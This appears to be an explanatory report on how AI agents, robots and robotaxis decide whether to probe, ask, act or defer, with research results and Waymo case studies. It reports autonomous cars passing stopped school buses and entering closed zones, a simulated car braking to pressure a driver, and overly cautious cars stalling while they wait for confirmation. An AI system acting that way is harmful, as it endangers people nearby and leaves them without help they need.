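In simulation, cooking with this robot took an average of 0.7 steps more than the 18.7 a recipe needed. Cooking with a robot that put more weight on gaining information took 7.0 extra steps, because it committed too early to specific ingredients such as an onion. Ghose and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm with two recipes. It needed one extra step for one recipe and three for the other, while the other methods needed between seven and ten. One of the researchers played the human cook, so these trials show that the method runs on a physical robot but not how well it would work with strangers.

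The robot arm in the factory could likewise turn its gripper so that the part faces the worker. This helps if the worker wants the part and does little harm if they want the screwdriver, provided the arm stays clear of the hand. The worker's next movement then shows which object they are reaching for.

### Legible motion

People can react usefully to a test move only if they understand it. If a self-driving car creeps forward to check what a pedestrian's wave meant, the pedestrian may not know whether the car is setting off or rolling to a stop, so their reaction may not clarify the wave.

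Legible motion is movement that lets an observer work out a robot's goal early. Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up the left of two parts that lie close together, and a worker needs the other. If the arm follows the shortest path, the worker can't tell which part it will pick up until the last moment. If it swings slightly to the left at the start, the path is longer, but the worker can immediately reach for the other part.

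To plan such a path, a robot can estimate how likely its true goal would seem to an observer at each moment. It then chooses a path that makes this probability high as early as possible. Long detours are penalized because a very wide swing might suggest that the arm is going somewhere else.

*Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review of research on people and humanoid robots, reports that explicit intent can make interaction more fluent and reduce effort. Experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) also wanted automated vehicles to communicate their intentions clearly.

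A test action, which reduces the agent's uncertainty about the person, can also be legible motion, which reduces the person's uncertainty about the agent. If the car at the kerb brakes early and obviously, the pedestrian can see that it will yield, and whether they then step out shows what the wave meant. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) models lane changes as this kind of two-way communication.

The two aims can also conflict. In Chakravarty and colleagues' junction scenario, the other driver took the car's small test moves as a commitment to cross first, and yielded. This avoided a deadlock, but a car should not appear committed to crossing first while it is still deciding whether to.

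### Objections to probing people

Many people would dislike a car that edged towards them to see what they would do. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether people accept this. Ji and colleagues asked 20 people to steer a dot through a crowd of other dots on a screen, and 80% said that none of the others had behaved unacceptably. This is weak evidence that people would accept probing in the street, because the researchers had toned down the robot's probing and had not told participants that one of the dots might be a robot, and nobody risked injury.

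Defenders of probing can reply that people probe each other too. When Ji and colleagues asked the same participants to judge another dot's personality by moving around it, all of them approached it. They were not very good at this, and 40% caused more than three collisions.

The purpose of the probe matters too. A delivery robot may need to know whether somebody will step left or right, but it doesn't need to know whether they are neurotic. Ji and colleagues' robot estimated this sort of trait, and the researchers hope the method will eventually help diagnose autism. They suggest protecting privacy by keeping only statistics about the whole crowd. That would help, but preferably a robot that probes strangers should not estimate their personalities at all.

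Agents can also use what they learn to pressure people. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the car braked in front of the fast driver until the driver changed lanes. The manoeuvre was meant to help, but the driver had not asked for it.

A probe may also change what it is supposed to measure. Sadigh and colleagues point out that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car probes them. A pedestrian may become frightened. Suppose that when the car creeps forward, 90% of people who are waving it on step back, but so do 60% of those who want to cross, because they are afraid of it. If the two intentions were equally likely at first, a step back raises the probability that the person is waving the car on from 50% to only 60%. If the car then drives on, it may have intimidated someone who wanted to cross. Yielding more obviously is a better test, because it frightens nobody and lets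 a pedestrian who wants to cross do so.

The model of human reactions may also be wrong. If distracted drivers yield 45% of the time instead of 20%, a yield should raise the probability of "attentive" to 67%, but the car will still calculate 82%. When Ji and colleagues tested their robot on simulated people who followed a different model from the robot's, it could still tell the groups apart but overestimated how aggressive normal people were. An agent should therefore rely on reactions that are hard to misread, such as the other car coming to a stop.

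The most serious objection is that some people do not notice the probe. In the junction example, the other driver keeps coming 45% of the time, and most of those drivers are distracted. Sadigh and colleagues' car did become more careful with distracted drivers, returning to its own lane, braking less sharply or backing out of the junction. But it did so only after starting the probe, when the distracted driver was already at risk.

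### What makes a probe safe

A test action should meet all of these conditions:

- **It is harmless if the person does not react.** Inching forward at a junction can pass this test if the car stays out of the other driver's path. Braking in front of a driver who is following closely fails it, because it is safe only if that driver brakes too.
- **There is time to undo it.** Suppose a car needs half a second to make a visible move, the pedestrian takes a second to react, and the car needs another half second to detect the reaction and respond. The test takes two seconds. In the earlier example of a child at the kerb 20 metres ahead, the car had 3.7 seconds at 10 mph but only 1.6 at 17 mph, so it could make the test only at the lower speed. Planning also takes time. Ji and colleagues' system needed 0.08 seconds per step with one person and 0.46 with 30.
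- **The reaction could change the agent's next action.** Otherwise, as with a question, the agent gains nothing by finding out.
- **The person can see the move and tell that it is tentative.** A slow creep that stops well short of the crossing is easier to interpret than a sudden lurch.
- **The risk stays below a fixed limit.** This holds however much the agent could learn.
- **The agent stops probing after a while.** In a later version of their game, Ji and colleagues made the robot less eager to gather information the longer it stayed near a player.
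- **No reaction does not count as permission.** If the pedestrian neither steps back nor steps out, they may not have seen the car move, so the car should stay where it is or back away.

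## Acting on the likeliest reading and accepting correction

A test move delays the main decision. If one reading is much more likely than the others, the agent can act on it straight away and change course if the person objects. For example, the robot arm holds out the part. If the worker says "no, the screwdriver", the arm draws back, and they have lost a couple of seconds.

Acting on the most likely reading and accepting correction works well when the agent is usually right. An assistant that would read its user correctly nine times out of ten, but always asks first, asks nine unnecessary questions for every mistake it prevents.

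Hesitation can also hurt people, including people who aren't part of the exchange. Suppose a firefighter waves at a robotaxi that is blocking a fire engine. The wave almost certainly means "move", and anyone trapped in the fire needs the car to go now.

Acting can teach the agent more than asking. The agent can ask only about doubts it already has, but someone reviewing a finished draft can also spot mistakes the agent never suspected. Many people who can't describe the slide layout they want can quickly point out what is wrong with a draft.

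### When a correction costs less than a question

The person has to answer a question every time, but has to make a correction only when the agent is wrong. Suppose a question takes 5 seconds of the person's time, and a mistake takes 20 seconds to correct and undo. An agent that is 90% sure then costs the person 2 seconds on average if it acts and 5 if it asks. Acting is better whenever

probability of being right > 1 − (cost of a question ÷ cost of a mistake)

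which comes to 75% here.

This assumes that the person catches every mistake. If a mistake that nobody catches costs ten minutes, the threshold rises quickly:

| Mistakes the person catches | Average cost of a mistake | Act if the reading is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 s | 75% |
| 95% | 49 s | 90% |
| 80% | 136 s | 96% |

### What the agent needs before it acts

The agent must be able to undo the action. It can move a file back to its old folder, but it can't unsend an email that a customer has read. Designers can make more actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing email for 30 seconds or moving files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. They should also consider harm to other people. Cancelling a mistaken restaurant booking takes one tap, but the restaurant may already have turned another diner away.

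Correction works only if the person notices the mistake. A worker sees at once which object a robot arm is holding out. But if a software agent guesses wrongly which customers to leave out of a sales report, the table may look normal, so the user's silence is poor evidence that the agent was right. If the agent was 70% sure of its reading, silence raises that to 92% when users object to 80% of mistakes, but only to 77% when they object to 30%. The agent can make mistakes easier to catch by stating its assumption beside the result, such as "I left out customers with no orders this year."

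There must also be time to correct a mistake. If a hand will reach the robot arm in 0.6 seconds, a worker who takes a second to notice the mistake and shout will be too late. In that case the arm should act only in ways that are harmless if it has misread the worker.

Finally, the agent may misread a correction too. "No" after a purchase could mean "wrong colour" or "I didn't want to buy anything". Even the best voice system that Lin and colleagues tested often mishandled requests that speakers changed in mid-sentence. A designer who relies on corrections should therefore test how well the agent responds to them. Corrections also become less useful as the agent does more work, just as late answers did for Gulati and colleagues' software agents.

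### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that treats a correction as a source of information and compares it with what a question would reveal. Much earlier research on clarifying questions assumed instead that a conversation ends when the assistant answers, so mistakes could not be corrected. REVOIR runs on an existing language model without extra training.

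For each turn of a conversation, REVOIR works through these steps:

1. The language model lists things the user might want. In the question-answering test described below, it lists five.
2. The model scores each intention from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and these weights are its belief.
3. The model drafts an answer and scores the draft against each intention. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the immediate value of acting.
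4. The model writes five possible questions. For each question and each intention, it simulates the user's reply, updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average score, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
5. If the user will be able to correct the answer, the model also simulates a correction for each intention. REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt to the value of acting.
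6. REVOIR asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it gives the answer.

Horvitz's thresholds rest on the same kind of comparison, but a designer had to supply the values that REVOIR estimates with a language model.

The calculation in step 5 is

value of acting = value of the draft now + chance of a correction × (value of the second attempt − cost of the correction)

Suppose a user asks about colleges in Rochester, and the assistant gives Rochester, New York, a weight of 0.7 and Rochester, Minnesota, a weight of 0.3. An answer about the right city scores 0.9, and one about the wrong city scores 0. Asking the user which city they mean and getting a reply lowers the score by 0.1 in total, and so does a correction.

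| Option | If the answer is final | If the user can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for New York | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.63 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.87 |
| Ask which Rochester | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 | 0.80 |

The assistant should ask a clarifying question first if its answer will be final. If the user can correct the answer, the assistant should answer at once unless the penalty for a correction is above 0.33, over three times the penalty for asking.

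To save computing time, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the largest weight, whatever the draft contains. That is correct in this example, but if the draft covered both cities, REVOIR would still put the chance at 30% even though the user would have nothing to correct. If the model is overconfident, REVOIR sets the chance too low.

### Answering questions with and without corrections

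Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, simulated the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the conversation ended after the first answer, while in the other, the simulated user could accept or correct the answer.

These are some results for the first version, with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the assistant:

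| Method | Questions per conversation | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.49 |
| REVOIR, lowest word budget | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR, highest word budget | 5.6 | 0.55 |
| Reasons in words, then asks or answers | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| Same, with a vote among 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| Asks until its belief is concentrated enough | 3.9 | 0.52 |
| Asks to gain information, highest word budget | 9.1 | 0.54 |
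| Sees the correct answer in advance | 0 | 0.62 |

The word budgets represent the user's patience. A message within the budget has no penalty. Above the budget, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the budget.

On this model, REVOIR's advantage came more from asking fewer questions than from giving better answers. With the lowest budget, it asked half as many questions as the ordinary reasoning agent and did about as well. The vote among 20 samples scored slightly higher than REVOIR but used far more computing. The method that asks to gain information is REVOIR with a different aim. It seeks certainty about the user's intention for its own sake, so it kept asking questions after its answers had stopped improving.

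Once users could correct the answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and its total of questions and corrections also fell. It averaged between 2 and 4 per conversation and scored 0.56 to 0.57. This total rose for every other method the researchers compared in this way. The information-seeking version's best score was 0.58, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections to reach it, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR's best score.

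The better method depends on how much an interruption matters. When corrections were possible, REVOIR was better as long as avoiding one question or correction was worth more than 0.002 points of answer score. Users who mind interruptions at all would probably give up that much score to avoid one.

The pattern was similar with GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model. When the first answer was final, the two other methods that track a belief came close to REVOIR's score but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents asked very few questions, especially at higher reasoning settings, and their answers were worse.

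### Cooking for a user with hidden preferences

The second test, ADAPT, is a text simulation of a household with more than 230 objects. The agent has to prepare a meal for a user with preferences it doesn't know, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Its score is the share of those preferences it satisfies.

REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask good questions in this setting, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an agent that always asked.

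Examples in the prompt account for part of this lead. The 59% is for users whose own preferences were among those examples, so the 56% for new users is more informative. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, roughly matching the agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

ADAPT is evidence that REVOIR chooses its questions well, but it doesn't show that acting first and accepting correction works, because the simulated users could not correct a finished meal. Asking also carried so small a penalty that a question was worthwhile if it raised the expected share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points.

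### Limits of the REVOIR experiments

Language models played the users in both tests. Human annotators who judged whether a user would accept an answer agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried an inattentive simulated user and found that REVOIR still did well. They call testing with real people an important next step.

REVOIR also plans only one step ahead. It values a question by how well it could act after the reply, so it may reject a question that becomes useful only when followed by a second one. For example, "Is this for work?" might not improve the answer much by itself, but it could lead to a more useful question, "Which client?" REVOIR can't fully mix questions with partial actions either, such as chopping the vegetables while it waits to hear about the milk.

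Neither test had a real deadline. The question-answering test measured the user's effort in words, so a ten-word reply counted the same whether it took three seconds or three hours. REVOIR's deliberation also takes time. With five questions and five intentions, it has to simulate 25 replies before it decides whether to ask, and for each reply it must update its belief and write a new draft. That is much too slow for a robot arm near a hand, though it may be fine for a software agent with an hour of work ahead.

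A wrong answer in these conversations did no harm before the user corrected it. In the Rochester example, asking first would be better if a wrong answer caused more than 0.23 of damage before the correction. An agent that deletes files or spends money could easily cause that much damage.

### OpenAI's written guidance

AI developers also tell their models when to assume and when to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, usually advises them to attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help. This doesn't apply when the task is too unclear or a mistake would be too serious. The model should first look for missing facts in the conversation or in files. OpenAI adds that trivial questions can waste the user's time, and that it may be better to state an assumption the user can correct.

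In one of OpenAI's own examples, the model should answer the Rochester question by listing colleges in Rochester, New York, and inviting the user to say if they meant another Rochester. But if a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", the model should ask whether they mean the baseball team in San Francisco, the American football team in New York or the baseball team in Japan. It can skip the question if its memory shows that the user is a San Francisco fan. Under the threshold formula, the two cases differ because one Rochester is a much likelier meaning than the other, while without context none of the three teams stands out enough.

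OpenAI also wants the model, where feasible, to ask a question and start preliminary work at the same time, which is especially useful when time is short. For example, an assistant planning a trip can compare flights while the user checks which hotel they want, without losing anything if the flights don't depend on the hotel.

The rules are stricter for actions with lasting effects. If a user asks for help clearing out an inbox, the model should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and show the user which newsletters it plans to cancel. It should prefer actions it can undo to actions the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a trial run. The model only has to tell the user about steps the request logically requires, but it should get confirmation for anything the request doesn't clearly imply.

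OpenAI gives these rules different levels of authority. The advice on assuming and asking is a guideline, which the context of a conversation can override. The rules on side effects are at the highest level, so neither users nor developers can override them.

For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on limits at the start. In one example, the model confirms the dates of a London trip, a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours before it books anything. OpenAI warns that asking for approval of every trivial step could teach users to approve everything automatically. Each agreement must have a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new one. Stopping is a conservative default, but if the model stops halfway through booking the trip, the user may have a flight and no place to stay.

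OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither entry mentions a change to these rules. The guidance is evidence of what OpenAI intends, but the company says in the document that its released models do not yet fully follow it.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo made a similar choice. Its early robotaxis were very deferential, according to Katherine Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed in WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). The company has since reprogrammed them to be "confidently assertive".

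Waymo said the change was "really necessary" to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, according to the car site MotorBiscuit. The reasoning is plausible. A car that yields to everyone may hardly move on a crowded street, as Millard-Ball's game-of-chicken model predicts, and it holds up the traffic behind it. Most drivers who seem about to yield do, so a car that acts on that reading will usually be right.

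Complaints followed. The WHRO interview mentions abrupt lane changes, illegal U-turns and risky manoeuvres. MotorBiscuit writes that passengers now report zigzagging and sharper braking, and quotes one as saying the cars get closer to other vehicles than a human driver would. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, called the change bizarre for a company whose main selling point was safety.

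In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 and issued a recall that December. Its recall filing listed no collisions. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

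Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department described three more cars in closed construction zones and one that tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

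Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for cars failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says both covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars, although another report put the number at 3,871. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

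These violations are serious, but they are weak evidence against assertive driving in particular. The regulators determined what the cars did, but not whether the new programming caused it. A car that enters a construction zone may have failed to recognise the closure, and a more timid car could make the same mistake.

Waymo's safety record doesn't show whether the change made its cars safer or more dangerous either. The company says its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, a figure that MotorBiscuit reports alongside a total of 100 million driverless miles. Even if that figure is right, it covers the whole fleet and doesn't isolate the effect of the change. To show that effect, Waymo would need to publish crashes and violations per mile from before and after the change, on comparable streets.

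The conditions for acting first suggest where assertiveness makes sense. A car that moves into a gap in slow traffic can return to its lane if the driver behind doesn't make room, and the driver can quickly signal the mistake by honking. But if the car drives on despite an officer's raised hand, the officer may have to step out of its way to correct it, and a second's delay in responding could injure somebody. Waymo can let its cars move assertively into gaps and still require them to stay stopped until an officer clearly waves them on.

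## Whether people can answer correctly and in time

Asking a person or handing them a decision is worthwhile only if they respond correctly and before the deadline. In the off-switch game, a person who erred one time in five cut the value of asking from 6 to 3.2, even with no time limit. Designers will make an agent ask often if they expect good, fast replies, and will otherwise prefer a safe default or an action the agent can undo.

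A driverless taxi that is unsure can request remote assistance, which is advice from a person elsewhere who does not drive the car. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that these exchanges "typically last only seconds", as TechYes' *Waymo remote assistance senate letter robotaxi philippines* (2026) reports. The company also said that its cars resolve most of their requests before a human responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. But in the winter of 2025–26, remote assistance failed in San Francisco because replies came late, and in Austin because a reply was wrong.

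### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm its choice before it went.

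The cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But confirmation requests spiked, and the backlog left some cars standing in the road waiting for replies. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only about 1,000 cars there, so the figure probably counts some cars more than once.

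People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff struggled to reach the company, and one response took almost an hour. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Several experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Three days later Waymo blamed the backlog, and it repeated this explanation at a city hearing in March 2026. If Waymo is right, the cars could reach the remote assistants, but there were too few to answer them all promptly.

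### Why the requests arrived together

Self-driving cars usually need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van or a fallen branch, so their requests are spread out over time. In a power cut, hundreds of cars meet the same problem and ask for help at once.

Suppose ten assistants look after 400 cars, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Together, the assistants can handle 20 requests a minute. Normally each car asks about once an hour, which makes 6 or 7 requests a minute in total. If the requests are independent, only about one request in 400 arrives when all ten assistants are busy.

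Now the power fails in an area containing 200 of the cars. Each car drives for two minutes, reaches a dark traffic signal and requests help. With 200 cars sharing 20 answers a minute, each gets an answer once every ten minutes, so it drives for two minutes and stands still for eight.

| Assistants | When cars ask | Time stopped for each request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At every dark signal | 8 minutes |
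| 20 | At every dark signal | 3 minutes |
| 40 | At every dark signal | About half a minute |
| 10 | At one dark signal in ten | About half a minute |

These figures leave out the other 200 cars, which would make the queue slightly worse. They also don't account for stalled cars blocking other cars, which may then need help too.

Waymo probably had little spare capacity in practice too. It had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). At that staffing level, if all the San Francisco cars had requested help at once, each assistant would have had about 14 requests, and nobody would have been free to help cars in other cities.

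The order of replies matters as well as their number. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what the shortage of staff alone would cause. Photographs from the power cut showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an assistant first answers the car at the back of such a jam, that car still can't move until the one in front does.

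### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo chose to have its cars ask for help less often. The company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, and its director of product management told the hearing that cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at unlit traffic lights. Waymo also said it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

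It makes sense for the cars to ask for confirmation less often. In the table, cutting requests by 90% helps as much as quadrupling the staff. Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days. If the cars can cross safely without them, the replies probably seldom changed what the cars did, so the checks were not worth a long wait.

The critics worry most about the next emergency. Koopman told Axios that the power cut was a preview of what will happen in an earthquake, and suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said "This is not an edge case", since California often loses power. After an earthquake, a message about dark signals would not be enough to decide, for example, whether a car can drive over a cracked road or under a hanging cable.

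A car also needs a safe place to wait for a reply. Smith wants a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition, and says a system that pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as Level 4. Under such a rule, a designer would have to check where the car stops before treating "stop and ask" as safe.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. The following account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

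1. Three other vehicles drove past the bus.
2. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth vehicle drove past.
4. A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No".
5. The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same.

There was no crash, but the car had been right to stop, and the human reply led it to do the wrong thing. Because the car was standing still, it could have waited longer for a better answer.

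The NTSB released these preliminary findings in March 2026 and has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the assistant answered "No". It later added an incident from 25 March to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

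Some of Waymo's trouble with school buses came from its software rather than from human error. The software defect behind its December 2025 recall let cars that had stopped for a bus set off again before the lights were off and the stop arms retracted, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

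An agent can protect itself against some wrong answers by treating a reply as evidence instead of as an order. Suppose the car was 90% sure that the bus's signals were active, and that remote assistants get this question wrong one time in 20. By Bayes' rule, a "No" lowers the probability that the signals are active from 90% to 32%. If passing an active school bus is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should drive on only when that probability is below 1%, so it should stay where it is and ask again.

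A single "No" would be enough only if assistants were wrong less than about once in 900 answers. Three "No" answers would also be enough if each assistant erred one time in 20 and their errors were independent. But the errors of three people watching the same poor video are not independent, and asking three people instead of one triples the load on a service that may already have a queue.

A "Yes" needs no such scrutiny, because it only confirms that the car should stay stopped.

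Waymo and six other companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office (2026) argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim. The case shows that a car able to reject bad advice can still accept it, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

### A robot that learns when help is useful

An agent can also learn which requests are likely to bring useful help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested this with a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor area. A person watched its progress on a map and could place a waypoint to guide it when it got stuck.

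The simplest way to trigger a request is with a fixed rule. In the study, the robot sent an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if it had explored no new ground for 10 seconds. A rule like this triggers a request even if the robot is about to free itself or the person can't do anything useful.

The researchers trained an adaptive policy on records of 134 simulated missions. The policy earned a reward when the robot explored new ground, and a much larger one when an alert led to human help that produced progress. It lost points if the help achieved nothing, or if nobody responded and the robot got going again on its own. The policy's network also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve. In later use, the robot asked for help mostly when it was unlikely to progress alone, and more often when help was likely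 to work.

Twenty people each supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts and one with each kind of alert, in random order. They had to check the robot's object detections at the same time, so their attention was divided. The averages were:

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
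| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The adaptive policy did better mainly by sending fewer useless alerts. By a rough calculation, it cut alerts that led to no progress from nine per session under the fixed rule to four, while useful alerts fell only from about eight to seven. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and people trusted the robot about equally in all three conditions.

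In a separate simulation, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without human help, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. Comparing the two outcomes is a good way to measure how much a request for help adds to what the agent would have achieved alone.

The study was small, most participants were novices, and a stuck robot could wait ten seconds without harm. Each participant also had only one robot. The researchers want to study several robots competing for one operator's attention, which is closer to what happened in San Francisco.

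### Drivers who have to take over

In conditional automation, a car drives itself but relies on a person in the driver's seat to take over on request. Late responses are far more dangerous in this arrangement because the car is usually moving when the request comes.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) reviews research on these handovers. In Feng's example, a driver is watching a film when the car nears roadworks and asks them to watch the road. They look up briefly and say, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene, or may only be going along with the request. After looking at the road, drivers may need more time to understand it, and more again before they can steer through it safely. Measuring readiness by when a driver first touches the wheel or a pedal therefore makes drivers seem ready sooner than they are.

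A question also uses up some of the time the driver needs. A car doing 60 mph takes 11 seconds to reach the roadworks from 300 metres away. If the driver needs 8 seconds to get ready, 3 are left, but asking "Which lane is open?" and hearing the answer might take 4. There is time for the question only if answering it also helps the driver get ready, and Feng considers it unresolved how well such engagement predicts control of the car. At 30 mph the car would take 22 seconds, enough for the driver to answer and then get ready.

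Feng therefore argues that a car should plan its questions and its driving together. Before it asks the driver anything, it should have a safe action ready in case the driver doesn't answer or answers unclearly. The Uber operator in Tempe took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, too late for a plan that depended on her taking over to work.

Taking over a driverless car from outside is slower. At the scene of a shooting, a police officer helped by Waymo's staff needed about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car, then nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive it to a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). In August 2025, an officer near Redwood City took about 30 minutes to get into and move a driverless car stranded close to a grass fire, according to Senator Cortese's office in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads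 to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

### People who approve without checking

A person who gets too many requests may stop reading them. OpenAI's guidance warns of this, and the Spot researchers cite alert fatigue as a reason to send fewer alerts. If the person approves every request without reading it, asking wastes time and makes the agent's actions look as if somebody had checked them.

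Suppose a software agent asks its user to approve 50 steps a day, and one of them would delete something important. A user who reads one request in five and approves the rest unread will let the harmful step through on four days out of five. Now suppose the agent asks only about the five riskiest steps, which include the harmful step on nine days out of ten. A user who reads all five will stop it on those nine days, while reading five requests a day instead of ten.

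A user's approval rate can't show whether they are checking the requests. In the first case, someone who read every request carefully would still approve 98% of them, because 49 of the 50 steps are harmless. Ten-minute sessions like those in the Spot study are also too short to detect fatigue that takes weeks to develop.

### New rules in California

California rules adopted in April 2026 require autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If officials close off an emergency area, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also set training and licensing standards for remote assistants.

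A state law, SB 1246, goes further from July 2028. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text. Manufacturers must have enough staff to respond immediately to every request, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they identify in their own planning. A car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

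An earlier draft required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that this ratio was unrelated to how often cars request help, and the final text omits it. The objection was reasonable, because in the queueing example the ratio would have required 133 assistants for 400 cars. That is more than three times as many as were needed during the power cut, and nearly all of them would have been idle on a normal day.

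The final version depends heavily on what a manufacturer chooses to plan for. A company that doesn't foresee a citywide power cut will not plan enough capacity for one. The duty to respond immediately also lapses when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars, which could easily happen in an earthquake. The law sets no standard for how often remote assistants must be right, so an immediate but wrong "No" about an active school bus would still meet its staffing requirement.

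Markey announced a federal bill in March 2026 that would set standards for assistants' qualifications and for the communication delay between them and the cars.

### What to measure

Companies have published little evidence of how well remote assistance works. None of the seven that replied to Markey disclosed how often assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic.

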